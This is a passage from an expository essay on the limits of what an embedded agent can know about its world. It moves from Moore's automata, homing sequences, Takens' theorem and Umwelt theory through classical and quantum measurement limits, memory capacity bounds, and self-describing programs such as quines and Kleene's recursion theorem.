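For each pair of these states, some experiment can tell the two apart. State 4 has a different reading from the others. Input *a* distinguishes 1 from 2, input *b* distinguishes 1 from 3, and either distinguishes 2 from 3. But an experimenter who sees a 0 and wants to know which of the three states produced it has to enter one input first. Input *a* sends both 1 and 3 to state 4, after which no reading can distinguish them. Input *b* does the same to 1 and 2. So no single experiment can establish that the machine started in state 1.

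The experimenter could find the answer with two copies of the machine in the same state, by entering *a* in one and *b* in the other. With only one copy, answering either question destroys the evidence for the other. Moore's result has therefore served as a model of uncertainty in quantum physics, although the machine is deterministic and its readings are exact. (Disturbance by physical measurement is a separate matter.) The initial state of some automata can be determined, so Calude and colleagues overstate the result when they summarise it as showing that this is impossible. In a three-state machine from their own paper, the input *aab* gives the readings 0011, 0100 or 1000, depending on the starting state, so one experiment identifies it.

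Finding the machine's *present* state is much easier. A *homing sequence* is a series of inputs after which the readings always identify the machine's current state. In the four-state machine, a single *a* is enough, even though it destroys evidence about the earlier state. If the readings before and after it are 1 and 0, the machine is now in state 2. If they are 0 and 1, it is in state 4, and if they are 0 and 0, it is in state 1.

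This works for any finite deterministic machine if, for every pair of states, some sequence of inputs gives different readings. The experimenter lists the states the machine could be in now, picks two, and enters a sequence that distinguishes them. The readings rule out at least one of the two. The remaining candidates may merge as the machine changes state, but their number can't increase, so the list gets shorter each round until one state is left.

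A *synchronizing sequence* brings the machine to the same state wherever it began, so the experimenter can know the final state without looking at the readings. The inputs *abbaab* always leave the four-state machine in state 3. *Studying homing and synchronizing sequences for Timed Finite State Machines* (2025) notes that for deterministic machines every synchronizing sequence is also homing, but the reverse is not true.

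A short homing sequence can be hard to find. *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata* (2026) notes that it is NP-hard to decide whether a machine has a homing sequence of at most a given length, so no known method is fast for every large machine. The paper also considers two machines that receive the same inputs but do not affect each other. A homing sequence for one, followed by a homing sequence for the other, is a homing sequence for the pair. Once the experimenter knows the state of the first machine, they can use its dynamics to track that state while the second sequence runs.

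Moore's result rules out some knowledge of the past, but an agent may still be able to learn the complete current state of its world. To do so, it has to take actions that it can't undo.

### Takens' theorem

Rank tests require linear dynamics, and Moore's machines have finitely many states. In *Detecting strange attractors in turbulence* (1981), Takens proved that a single sensor can be enough to tell apart the states of a much wider range of smooth systems. His example was a fluid between two cylinders, with the inner one rotating. Experimenters recorded one component of the fluid's velocity at one point, in one case 8,192 times, and he wanted to know what could be inferred from such a record about the motion of the whole fluid.

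Takens' theorem applies to systems whose possible states form a smooth, bounded space of dimension *m*, so that *m* numbers specify a state, and whose dynamics are smooth, deterministic and reversible. If one quantity is recorded at 2*m* + 1 equally spaced times, then for a generic choice of dynamics and quantity, different states give different lists of readings. *Generic* means that an arbitrarily small change to the dynamics or the quantity is enough to remove any exception.

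Counting equations gives a rough reason for the number 2*m* + 1. It takes 2*m* numbers to specify a pair of states. For the two states to give the same list of readings, those numbers must satisfy 2*m* + 1 equations, one for each reading. There is one more equation than there are numbers to adjust, so in general no two different states give the same readings. A linear system needs only *n* readings because whether the readings match depends only on the difference between the two states, which has *n* numbers.

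The velocity sensor on the cart is one of these fragile exceptions. If its reading is instead the velocity plus a tiny fraction ε of the position, the observability matrix has rows (ε, 1) and (ε, ε + 1), and its determinant is ε². The determinant is nonzero unless ε is zero, so even the slightest dependence on position makes the cart observable.

*A topological delay embedding theorem for infinite-dimensional dynamical systems* (Robinson, 2005) describes two ways in which the reconstruction is faithful. Each state corresponds to exactly one list of readings, and as the system moves from one state to the next, its list shifts by one reading. Someone with a long enough record could therefore follow the dynamics without knowing the laws behind them, but would not know what the states were physically. For example, they might have a list of fluid velocities at one point but no method for converting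 it into a picture of the whole flow.

Robinson also warns that the assumptions are restrictive and hard to verify. A fluid has a velocity at every point, so its state contains infinitely many numbers and Takens' original theorem does not cover it. But many fluids and similar systems settle into a much smaller set of states, called an *attractor*, whose dimension *d* is finite. Robinson proved that if flat spaces of finite dimension can closely approximate the attractor, more than 2*d* readings are enough to distinguish the states on it, for almost every choice of measured quantity. The result also requires that not too many states recur exactly after a small number of sampling intervals, the kind of coincidence that hid the particle's velocity in the MIT example.

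A result that holds for almost every sensor can still fail for the one an experimenter would most like to use. Robinson discusses the complex Ginzburg–Landau equation for waves on a circle. It allows two waves to travel in opposite directions and agree at one fixed point for all time, so a sensor at that point can't tell them apart. The two waves are mirror images about the sensor, as in the ring with only cell 11 in view, and the remedy is also the same. Repeated readings at two points close enough together distinguish all the states on the attractor, for almost every choice of sufficiently many reading times.

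### From small systems to a universe

A few local sensors can therefore be enough for an agent to know the complete state of a small system whose dynamics it knows. The agent in the ring sees only two cells outside its body and can eventually account for all hundred. So the fact that an agent sees only a small part of the world doesn't prove that it can't know the whole. However, these results depend on conditions that an inhabitant of a whole universe can't take for granted.

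Kalman's test and Moore's experiments assume that the dynamics are known. Moore also proved that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine among all possible machines. For any record of readings, some larger machine would have produced the same record but will behave differently later, just as a longer ring matched the bookkeeper's data until a surprise arrived. Kalman found a related limit for linear systems. The relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a system that inputs can influence and outputs can reveal. A stable system and an unstable one can give the same responses, so the responses may not show whether a system is stable.

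The rank test also assumes exact readings. It gives a yes or a no, and a yes can be worth very little once there is noise. Take the almost-blind velocity sensor with ε = 0.001, and suppose that each reading may be wrong by 0.001. The change between the two readings, divided by ε, gives the velocity, which may now be wrong by 2 metres per second. Working out the position requires a second division by ε, and the error grows to as much as 2 kilometres. The cart is observable and its position is still unknown for any practical purpose. (An agent can combine many noisy readings by updating a belief state, which belongs with planning.)

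The number of readings that Takens' theorem calls for also grows with the dimension of the system. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each with three coordinates of position and three of velocity, so the theorem calls for about 3 × 10²³ readings. At a billion readings a second, this would take ten million years. Robinson's extension helps when friction or something like it has drawn a system towards a small attractor. An isolated system that obeys Newton's laws never contracts in this way, so the extension gives no reason to expect a whole universe to have so few relevant dimensions.

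In all these results, the experimenter is outside the system, chooses inputs freely, reads the sensors without affecting anything else, and keeps the record outside the state. An embedded agent is part of the system it measures. It also has only one world, so it can't try a different input on a second copy.

### What part of the world is accessible to an agent

An agent that can't identify the complete state may still be able to identify part of it. Ay and Löhr (2018) define that part in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*. They take the word *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used it for the aspects of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. A bee and a person in the same meadow, for example, have different Umwelten.

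Their definition uses indistinguishability in the form given above, with probabilities. Two world states are *sensorily equivalent* if every infinite sequence of actions gives the same distribution of sensor readings from both. Equivalent states form a class. The agent's Umwelt consists of the questions about the world that have the same answer for every state in any given class. For someone who watches only cell 11 of the ring, there are 2⁵⁰ classes of 2⁵⁰ states each. This person's Umwelt includes whether cells 10 and 12 differ, but not what cell 61 holds.

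Under this definition, an observer that can't act may still have a rich Umwelt, because it can make distinctions from its readings alone. An agent without sensors has no Umwelt, however much it changes its surroundings, because it can't sense the changes. An agent's actions enlarge its Umwelt only if they have consequences it can sense.

An agent can also model its Umwelt perfectly and still be wrong about the world. Ay and Löhr give an example with five states and a passive observer. In states 1, 4 and 5, the sensor shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. In state 2 it always shows 0, and in state 3 it always shows 1. State 1 leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and both lead to state 4. Once in state 4 or 5, the world stays there.

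The second reading is 0 or 1 with equal probability whether the world starts in state 1 or state 4. From state 1, this is because the world has moved to state 2 or state 3, and from state 4, it is because the sensor is random there. All the other readings are random in both cases, so states 1, 4 and 5 form a single class. An outside observer who knows the dynamics would separate state 1 from the other two because it has different successors. But the agent can assume that state 1 behaves exactly like state 4, and none of its readings will ever be evidence against this.

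Ay and Löhr prove that an agent can always replace the world's true dynamics with dynamics that refer only to the classes, provided that the world's states form a compact space (roughly, one that is bounded and has no missing edges) and its dynamics and sensors are continuous. The new model gives the right probabilities for every sequence of readings under every sequence of actions. Calude and colleagues prove a similar result for finite deterministic machines. Merging all the states with identical responses produces the smallest machine that responds to every input exactly as the original does, and this machine is unique apart from the names of its states. An agent can therefore make perfect predictions with a false model of the world that produces its readings.

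The Umwelt is an upper limit on what an agent can find out. The definition compares the readings that would follow from the same state under every possible sequence of actions, but an agent carries out only one sequence. In the four-state machine above, each state forms its own class, so the entire machine belongs to the experimenter's Umwelt. However, an experimenter with only one copy of the machine may never find out which state it started in.

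## Measurement: what a physical observer can learn by interacting

The bookkeeper kept its readings of the ring outside the ring and could look at a cell without affecting it. An agent inside the ring can register what cell 11 holds only if cell 11 affects one of the agent's own cells. Under the rule, cell 10 becomes 1 if cells 9 and 11 differ, so if cell 9 holds a 0, cell 10 copies cell 11. But an agent that does not know what cell 9 held can learn nothing about cell 11 from the new value of cell 10. The old value of cell 10 also helps determine what cell 11 becomes, so cell 11 may no longer hold the value that cell 10 has just copied.

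An *epistemic horizon* is a limit, set by the physics of the observer and the object, on what the observer can learn. Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024), in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, looked for such limits in a deliberately simple model called *nomic toy theory* ("nomic" means "relating to laws"). It contains classical particles that follow deterministic laws and have an exact position and momentum at every moment. Observers are made of the same kind of particles as everything else. The forces are simple, like those of ideal springs, so each new position or momentum is a weighted sum of the old ones, possibly plus a constant.

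### One particle and two pointers

The simplest observer in this world is a single particle that serves as a pointer. The observer can read the pointer's position but has no access to its momentum. Let *q* and *p* be the position and momentum of the object, and *x* and *y* those of the pointer. The following interaction measures the object's position:

new *q* = *q*, new *p* = *p* − *y*, new *x* = *x* + *q*, new *y* = *y*.

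If the observer knows that the pointer started at zero, its final position gives *q*. But the interaction also changes the object's momentum by an amount *y* that the observer does not know. Even an observer who knew the momentum beforehand would no longer know it.

In an example adapted from Fankhauser and colleagues, a second pointer then measures the object's momentum. This leaves the momentum unchanged but shifts the object's position by the second pointer's momentum. Suppose the object starts at position 3 with momentum 5, and the pointers have momenta 4 and 2, both unknown to the observer.

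| | Object's position | Object's momentum | First pointer | Second pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| After the position measurement | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| After the momentum measurement | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The final readings, 3 and 1, describe the particle completely and correctly, but only as it was between the two measurements. The observer can't work out the momentum the particle started with or the position it has now.

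The observer might try to measure the first pointer's momentum in advance, using a third pointer. But that would shift the first pointer's position by the third pointer's unknown momentum, so the first pointer would no longer start at a known position. Each additional pointer brings in another unknown. (Other difficulties for observers who measure themselves belong with self-knowledge.)

### Compatible quantities

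Fankhauser and colleagues prove that no other interaction would do better. The proof uses the *Poisson bracket*, a number calculated from two quantities. For *aq* + *bp* and *cq* + *dp*, where *q* and *p* are the position and momentum of one particle, the bracket is *ad* − *bc*. If the quantities involve several particles, the bracket is the sum of *ad* − *bc* over the particles. A particle's position and momentum have a bracket of 1, and any two positions have a bracket of 0. Two quantities are *compatible* if their bracket is 0.

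The laws of the toy theory preserve brackets. Suppose one pointer's final position could reveal the object's original position, and another pointer's final position could reveal its original momentum.

1. The two pointer positions have a bracket of 0. The formulas that give them in terms of the starting values must therefore have a bracket of 0 too.
2. One formula contains *q* and the other contains *p*, which contributes 1 to the bracket.
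3. The pointers' own starting values must contribute −1 to cancel this. Their starting positions can't do so alone, so at least one formula must contain a pointer's starting momentum.
4. The observer doesn't know that momentum, so it can't work out the object's original value from that reading.

An observer of this type can therefore learn several quantities together only if they are all compatible. An object made of *n* particles has 2*n* variables, and at most *n* independent quantities can be compatible, so the observer can learn at most half of what there is to know. The half need not consist of positions. For two particles on a line, the distance between them is compatible with their total momentum, so an observer could learn both and still not know where either particle is.

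The proof assumes that the pointer's momentum could have any value. With continuous positions and momenta, the limit becomes much weaker if the observer knows even roughly what that momentum is. For example, the laws allow an interaction after which one pointer reads 1,000*q* + 1,000,000*x* and the other reads 1,000*p* − *y*, where *x* and *y* are the first pointer's starting position and momentum. The bracket is 0, as required. If the observer knows that *x* is zero and *y* is between −1 and 1, they learn the object's position exactly and its momentum to within 0.001. A stronger interaction would reduce the error further. Fankhauser and colleagues note that classical mechanics preserves the volume of a set of possible states but allows the set to be stretched and squeezed. Their limit is therefore strict only for observers who know nothing about some of their apparatus's variables.

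### Records, ready states and 27 cases

In August 2026, Gonda and colleagues extended the theory to find out which assumptions about the observer produce the limit. They vary three things.

- The *manifest variable* is the part of the observer's physical state that counts as its record. It may be the same in every state, so that there is effectively no record. It may cover half of the observer's variables, such as the pointer positions, or it may cover all of them.
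- The *ready state* is what the observer knows in advance about the apparatus that enters the interaction. This may be nothing, half of its variables or its exact state.
- The type of learning may be *retrodiction*, which concerns the object's state before the interaction, or *prediction*, which concerns its state afterwards. It may also be learning by *repeatable measurement*, which reveals something about the object that is still true afterwards. A second observer who repeats the measurement then gets the same result.

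With three options for each, there are 27 combinations. In 13 of them the observer can learn nothing about the object, in five it can learn at most half, and in nine it can learn everything. The 13 include all nine combinations with no record, which the table omits. It lists the remaining 18 combinations.

| Known about the apparatus beforehand | Observer's variables in the record | Retrodiction | Repeatable measurement | Prediction |
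|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Half | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nothing | All | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| Half | All | Everything | Half | Everything |
| Everything | Half | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Everything | All | Everything | Everything | Everything |

The 2024 theorem covers the retrodiction case in the third row. The limit would disappear if the observer had access to its own momentum. If the observer with two pointers could read their momenta, 4 and 2, as well as their positions, it could correct for both kicks and work out the particle's state before, between and after the measurements. The fourth row therefore lists "everything" for both retrodiction and prediction.

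But the particle would still have received the kicks, and an observer who repeated the procedure would get different readings. Gonda and colleagues prove that no interaction avoids this. Even an observer whose record is its entire physical state can learn only half of the object's variables by repeatable measurement if its apparatus is only half known at the start. They consider this their most important result.

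A disturbance can help prediction if it leaves a matching trace in the record. Gonda and colleagues use this to construct an interaction, suggested by Google's AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro, that allows perfect prediction. The observer can then tell exactly what state the object has ended up in, but it can't use apparatus it only partly knows to put the object into an exact state of its choice.

The limit disappears completely if the apparatus starts in a fully known state. The observer then knows the size of every kick in advance, and the last step of the proof fails. If both pointers are known to start with zero momentum, for instance, there are no kicks at all, and the two readings give the particle's position and momentum before, during and after the measurements. This works even if the record contains only pointer positions, although the observer then needs at least twice as many particles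 as the object. (How much a memory can hold is a question of size.)

### Why the present is harder to know than the past

The second row shows that an observer that knows nothing about its apparatus can still learn everything about an object's past state. It can do this through a *swap*, an interaction in which the object and the apparatus exchange states. Afterwards, the apparatus holds the object's old state, which serves as the observer's record. The object holds the apparatus's old state, which the observer did not know, so the observer has no information about the object's present state. In Moore's four-state machine, by contrast, one input was enough to identify the present state but could destroy the evidence about the starting state.

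Retrodiction only requires the information to end up in the record, while prediction requires it to be in both the record and the object at once. Gonda and colleagues compare this second requirement to broadcasting. Reversible laws make it impossible to meet if the apparatus starts in a wholly unknown state.

To see why, suppose that the object and the apparatus each hold one bit, and that the laws never take two different states to the same state. If both bits are unknown, there are four possible joint states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A reversible law can only rearrange these four, so all of them are still possible after the interaction. Whether the apparatus then holds a 0 or a 1, the object could hold either. The record is therefore no evidence about the object's present state, whatever the interaction was.

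If the apparatus is known to start with a 0, only 00 and 10 are possible, with the object's bit written first. A law that flips the apparatus's bit whenever the object holds a 1 takes these states to 00 and 11. The record now matches the object. According to Gonda and colleagues, the impossibility for unknown apparatus holds in every theory with reversible laws, not just in their own. (It doesn't apply to the ring, whose rule takes a ring of all 0s and a ring of all 1s to the same next state.)

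### Where known starting states could come from

An observer therefore needs apparatus in a state it already knows something about, and no process in the toy theory can produce such a state from an unknown one. Fankhauser and colleagues had argued that an observer could check its pointer first and measure only if the pointer is in the right place. Gonda and colleagues withdraw this argument because the pointer might rarely be in the right place and, more seriously, because checking the pointer and acting on the result is itself a physical process that may require a motion the laws do not allow.

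They suggest that the supply may go back to the beginning of the universe. If the universe started in a state of low entropy, it would contain sources of order, such as sunlight, that living things could use to learn about their surroundings. But an observer can't prove that its apparatus started in the state it assumes. It can only gather evidence that such assumptions have been reliable, and everything it learns depends on them. If the pointer in the example had started at 2 instead of 0, it would have ended at 5, and the observer would have concluded that the particle was at 5 instead of 3, with nothing in the reading to reveal the mistake. This makes it harder to meet the requirement that an agent can tell that its description is correct.

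Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, shows how much of this resource a given amount of knowledge requires. A system's *entropy* is a measure of how random its state is, and its *negentropy* is the amount by which its entropy falls short of the maximum. A memory known to contain 100 zeros has 100 bits of negentropy, while a memory filled by tossing coins has none. Ebtekar's models are cellular automata whose detailed laws are deterministic and reversible but whose behaviour looks random to anyone who can't see the finest details. For any two separate systems A and B in such a model,

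negentropy of A and B together = negentropy of A + negentropy of B + mutual information.

The *mutual information* of two systems is the number of bits that the state of one reveals about the state of the other. The negentropy of the two systems together is the sum of their separate negentropies and their mutual information. None of these terms can be negative, so a memory can't contain more information about an object than the negentropy of the two together. If nothing else interacts with them, that total can't increase.

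Copying a bit can turn negentropy into mutual information. Suppose the object holds a random bit and the memory holds a known 0, so the memory has one bit of negentropy and the object has none. After the copying, each looks random on its own, so neither has any negentropy. The total is still one bit, but it is now mutual information. If an object is as random as possible, the memory must use up one blank bit for every bit it learns, or get negentropy from somewhere else. As Ebtekar puts it, "knowledge comes from negentropy". A swap doesn't use up blank bits, but it is consistent with this rule because the equation counts only the memory's information about the object's current state, which is zero after a swap.

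The supply of negentropy is not the main obstacle to recording the exact state of a single object. At room temperature, a bit of negentropy is equivalent to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ebtekar calculates that copying 125 terabytes of random data creates 10¹⁵ bits of mutual information, equivalent to about 3 microjoules. A household object has more than 10²³ bits of physical entropy, so recording its exact state would take at least a hundred million copies of that size, but only about 300 joules.

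An observer has no source of negentropy outside the world, so what it knows about the rest of the world can't exceed the negentropy of the entire world. In a world close to maximum entropy, no part could know much about the rest, however large its memory was.

### The unknown quantum state

The toy theory and Ebtekar's models are classical. In quantum theory, a system's state determines the probability of each outcome of every possible measurement. *Is the quantum state (an) observable?* (Busch, 1996) sets out several proofs that nobody can determine the unknown state of a single system by measuring it.

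One of these proofs is very short. To distinguish a state φ from a state ψ with certainty, an experimenter needs a measurement with an outcome that always occurs in φ and never occurs in ψ. Quantum theory represents an outcome by an operator *E*, which acts on states much as a matrix acts on a column of numbers. The two requirements mean that *E*φ = φ and *E*ψ = 0. The *overlap* of the two states, written ⟨φ|ψ⟩, must then be zero:

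⟨φ|ψ⟩ = ⟨*E*φ|ψ⟩ = ⟨φ|*E*ψ⟩ = 0.

The middle step is valid because operators that represent outcomes can act on either side of an overlap. Therefore, no measurement can distinguish with certainty between two states whose overlap is not zero.

Suppose someone receives an electron whose spin points along either the *x* axis or the *y* axis, with equal probability. The overlap between the two spin states is about 0.71. Busch calculates that the best measurement would let them guess the axis correctly about 85% of the time. They could instead choose a measurement that never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives no answer. By his formula, it would give an answer at most about 29% of the time.

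Measuring the same system repeatedly does not avoid this limit. Busch proves that if a measurement leaves every possible state unchanged, the probabilities of its outcomes are the same for every state, so it provides no information. He also shows that whenever the change caused by a measurement is successfully undone, the information from that measurement is lost. Some physicists had proposed such reversals as a way to measure the same system again. To build up statistics, an experimenter needs many systems in the same state.

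If an observer could determine the quantum state of a single system, people could also send signals faster than light. Suppose two distant experimenters each take one particle from an entangled pair, whose spins are correlated although neither particle has a definite spin state of its own. When the first experimenter measures one particle, the other particle takes on a definite spin state. If the second experimenter could detect that change, the first could instantly send one bit by choosing whether to measure. The limit on what an observer can learn about a quantum state therefore helps prevent faster-than-light signaling, which the arguments about locality rule out.

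The limit applies to unknown states that already exist. An experimenter can still prepare a known state by making a repeatable measurement and keeping only the systems that give the desired outcome. The experimenter then knows each remaining system's present quantum state, but not its state before the measurement.

In 2004 the physicist Robert Spekkens proposed a toy theory of classical particles. It assumes that even an observer who knows as much as possible about a system lacks as much knowledge about it as they have. This assumption alone reproduces many quantum phenomena. For certain systems, it reproduces all the states and measurements of the stabiliser subtheory, a restricted version of quantum theory. Fankhauser and colleagues derive the same limit on knowledge from how observers interact with objects, so Spekkens' assumption follows from what observers are made of and what they know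 about their apparatus.

Starting the apparatus in a fully known state removes the classical limit but not the quantum one. In a second version of his proof, Busch lets the apparatus start in a definite quantum state and interact with the object in any way that quantum theory allows. The apparatus still can't distinguish overlapping states with certainty.

Another difference is that the toy particles always have definite positions and momenta, which fix the outcome of every measurement in advance. Fankhauser and colleagues point out that quantum systems violate conditions that any classical account of this type must satisfy. Extending the theory is also difficult because physicists disagree about what the underlying state of a quantum system is, and because an observer and an object may not have separate states. Gonda and colleagues leave open whether all of quantum theory could describe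 how a deeper world appears to observers inside it.

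## Size: whether a part can store a description of the whole

The bookkeeper who recovered the ring's state could write down 88 readings outside the ring. The agent can store information only in its own ten cells, which have 1,024 possible states, while the ring has 2¹⁰⁰. If every arrangement of the ring is possible, each state of the agent is compatible with 2⁹⁰ (more than 10²⁷) states of the ring.

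Demski and Garrabrant write that "an agent can't fit inside its own head." A fully detailed model of the environment would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would be as big as the whole agent. Their remark combines two worries, that a small memory has too few states to describe a large world and that a description can't include whoever writes it. The second worry is much weaker than the first.

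### What the counting proves

Suppose each pattern in the agent's ten cells stands for one complete state of the ring. There are 1,024 patterns, so the agent can represent at most 1,024 of the ring's roughly 10³⁰ states. Better sensors, longer observation or a cleverer code would not raise this limit. The agent therefore can't distinguish all possible states of its world.

The agent can still sometimes know which state is the actual one, because 2⁹⁰ is an average and the possible states may be spread unevenly across the patterns in its cells. Suppose the ring can start in any state, except that if the agent's ten cells all hold 0, the other 90 must too. That leaves 1,023 × 2⁹⁰ + 1 possible states, almost as many as before. Only one of them has ten 0s in the agent's cells, so anyone who knows the restriction and sees those 0s knows the state of the entire ring. With any other pattern in the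 ten cells, 2⁹⁰ possibilities remain.

Counting therefore limits the number of world states that an agent could identify, and leaves open whether the actual state is one of them. (Breuer's theorem, about observers who measure a system that contains them, belongs with self-knowledge.)

### What prior knowledge leaves over

An agent needs no memory for possibilities it can already exclude. If it knows that exactly one of the other 90 cells holds a 1, seven of its own cells can record which one. Whether an agent can store a description of the whole therefore depends on how many possibilities its prior knowledge leaves.

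Knowing the laws may not shorten the description much. From step 2 onwards, the ring's rule guarantees an even number of 1s among every fourth cell, whether counting starts at cell 1, 2, 3 or 4. This excludes 15 of every 16 arrangements but shortens a complete description by only four bits, from 100 to 96.

Knowing the large-scale facts helps more. If all the microscopic states that fit these facts are equally likely, the world's entropy is the number of bits needed to specify one of them. Physicists usually give entropy in units of Boltzmann's constant, *k*, where one unit equals about 1.44 bits.

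*How greedy is the Universe?* (Izaurieta, Quinzacara and Valdivia, 2026) puts the entropy of the observable universe at about 10¹⁰⁴ *k*, nearly all of it in supermassive black holes. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues, 2024) puts the entropy of these black holes closer to 10¹⁰² *k*, with an uncertainty about as large as the estimate. *Cosmological Budget of Entropy from Merging Black Holes* (Chen, Jani and Kephart, 2026) compares published values ranging from 10¹⁰¹ to 10¹⁰⁴ *k*. The entropy of the cosmic microwave background is much more certain, because it depends only on the radiation's temperature and the volume of the observable universe. Profumo and colleagues calculate it to be 5.2 × 10⁸⁹ *k*, or about 7.5 × 10⁸⁹ bits.

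An agent that relied on large-scale facts, instead of updating an exact record by calculation, would also be missing more information about the exact state every year as entropy increases. Izaurieta and colleagues calculate that black holes in the observable universe now add nearly 10⁹⁴ *k* of entropy a year, more than ten thousand times the entropy of the whole microwave background.

### How much a memory can hold

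Physics also limits the other side of the comparison. The *Bekenstein bound*, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, gives the most information that a region of radius *R* and energy *E* can contain:

number of bits ≤ 2π*ER* / (ħ*c* ln 2),

where ħ is Planck's reduced constant and *c* is the speed of light. A memory with a mass of 1 kilogram and a radius of 10 centimetres could therefore hold at most 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. Storing the exact state of the microwave background would take at least 3 × 10⁴⁷ such memories.

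Lloyd writes in *Computational capacity of the universe* that only black holes reach the bound. He calculates the maximum for matter and energy without gravity by supposing that all the matter turns into radiation. The same method gives the 1-kilogram memory a capacity of roughly 3 × 10³¹ bits. Storing the state of the microwave background would take more than 10⁵⁸ kilograms of such memories. The density and volume that Profumo and colleagues use give a mass of about 10⁵⁴ kilograms for all the dark matter in the observable universe.

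Lloyd estimates that the matter and energy of the universe could register about 10⁹⁰ bits if every degree of freedom of every particle served as memory. Including gravity raises the estimate to about 10¹²⁰ bits, although he cautions that an accurate figure requires a quantum theory of gravity. The entropy of the black holes can exceed 10⁹⁰ because it belongs to this gravitational part. His deliberately high estimate for all the world's computers in 2001 is 10²¹ bits.

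These figures show that nothing like a person or a robot could store an exact microscopic record of the world, if the world's state is typical of those that fit the large-scale facts. A highly regular state might need far less storage.

### Short descriptions of large worlds

A billion zeros take up a billion bits, but a very short program can print them. The *algorithmic information content* of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the ring starts with a single 1 in cell 50. After 45 steps, 16 scattered cells hold a 1. Listing all the values would take 100 bits, but someone who knows the rule could work them out from the starting cell and the number of steps, which together take 13 bits.

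Few states have such recipes. There are only 1,024 strings of ten bits, so in any given language at most 1,024 states of the ring have a ten-bit recipe. Compression changes which states a small memory can describe, but doesn't increase their number. A small agent can store its world's state only if that state is regular enough to have a short recipe.

Tegmark (1996) argues in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* that the *wave function*, the quantum state of our universe as a whole, may be exceptionally regular.

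1. Soon after the Big Bang, the wave function had a simple form that a short program could specify.
2. It has since evolved according to the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic. A program for the present wave function therefore needs little more than the initial one, the equation and the time elapsed.
3. Quantum theory does not allow matter to be perfectly uniform, and gravity amplified the tiny initial fluctuations. The wave function is now a combination, or superposition, of very different arrangements. In one of them the Earth is here, and in another it is a metre further north.
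4. Observers constantly interact with their surroundings, and this prevents them from experiencing more than one of these arrangements, or *branches*.

The collection of all branches can contain less information than a single branch, because the collection can be simple even though each branch is complicated. Similarly, a few words specify the set of all numbers between 0 and 1, but a typical number in that set has endless digits with no pattern. A physicist who measures the spins of *n* atoms gets a random-looking list of *n* ups and downs, but the superposition of all possible lists is no harder to describe than the state before the experiment.

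The argument assumes a simple initial state and that the Schrödinger equation always holds. Tegmark acknowledges that if measurements select one outcome at random, as some versions of quantum theory hold, each spin measurement adds a bit to the description of the whole. Ćirković, in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, adds that the branches must be completely separate, since correlations between them could hold an enormous amount of information, and that black holes must not destroy information.

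Even if all of this is right, the short description would be of little use to an agent. It would specify the state of the whole universe, but the agent could not work out from it which branch it was in or whether it was raining outside. Tegmark himself holds that describing a single branch takes an enormous amount of information, and Ćirković argues that only information of this kind matters to physics. An agent that wants to know the present microscopic state of the world it observes therefore still faces the storage problem.

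An agent that stored a program for the universe would also have to run it to get a description of the present. Tegmark points out that algorithmic information depends only on a program's length, not its running time. Lloyd uses a theorem of quantum mechanics to limit how fast any computer could do this. A system of energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ elementary operations per second. He estimates that the universe can have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, and that a quantum computer would need at least as many to simulate its history. A 1-kilogram computer using all its mass-energy could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, so the simulation would take about 6 × 10⁶¹ years.

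Some worlds allow shortcuts. To forecast a cell of the ring 64 steps ahead, the bookkeeper only needs to compare the present values of the two cells 64 places away, one in each direction. The cell will hold a 1 exactly when those values differ. Lloyd's minimum applies only if our universe has no such shortcuts. Without a shortcut, even an agent with a complete recipe for its world would face what Demski and Garrabrant call *logical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about the consequences of what it knows.

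### Descriptions that contain themselves

The other worry is infinite regress. A complete description of the world has to include the agent, and therefore the agent's description, which must include a description of itself, and so on. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) treats a recursion of this sort as a constraint on simulating the universe from inside it. If the argument were valid, no finite memory would be large enough.

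But a text can contain complete instructions for producing itself. For example:

Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction again, including the part in quotation marks. There is no regress, because the quoted phrase supplies both halves of the result. A program that prints its own source code in this way is called a *quine*.

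The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version in 1938. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates it as saying that, for any computable procedure *f* that turns each program into another program, there is a program *e* that does exactly what *f*(*e*) does. If *f* turns each program into one that prints it, then *e* is a quine. A program can therefore use its own text in any calculation. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) uses this technique to design a set of tiles that form larger blocks, which fit together just as the tiles do. The tiles in each block carry out a computation that has to refer to its own program. The computation doesn't need a second copy of the program, because it can look up each bit where the program is already stored.

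The state of a machine includes the contents of its memory and any half-finished results, as well as the text of the program it runs. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that a computer can describe all of this and the rest of its universe. He divides a universe into a computer and its environment. Let *g*(*t*, *w*, *n*) be the state of both at time *t* if the environment starts in state *w* and the computer starts with program *n*. He assumes that *g* is computable and that the computer can run any program on data from its environment.

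For a fixed time *t*, there is a procedure that turns any program *n* into one that calculates *g*(*t*, *w*, *n*) from *w*. By Kleene's theorem, some program *n*\* computes the same function as the program this procedure makes from *n*\*. If the computer starts with *n*\* and receives *w*, it will eventually output the state of the entire universe at time *t*, including its own state.

One of Wolpert's examples helps explain this. Suppose the computer has to describe the universe at step 1,000. It stores the initial state of its environment and then only counts to 1,000. Its own state at step 1,000 is easy to describe because it consists of the stored data, the number 1,000 and a few internal settings. The computer then records these settings, calculates the state of the environment at step 1,000, and adds the result. Its memory now contains a complete description of the universe at step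 1,000, but it finished that description after the step had passed.

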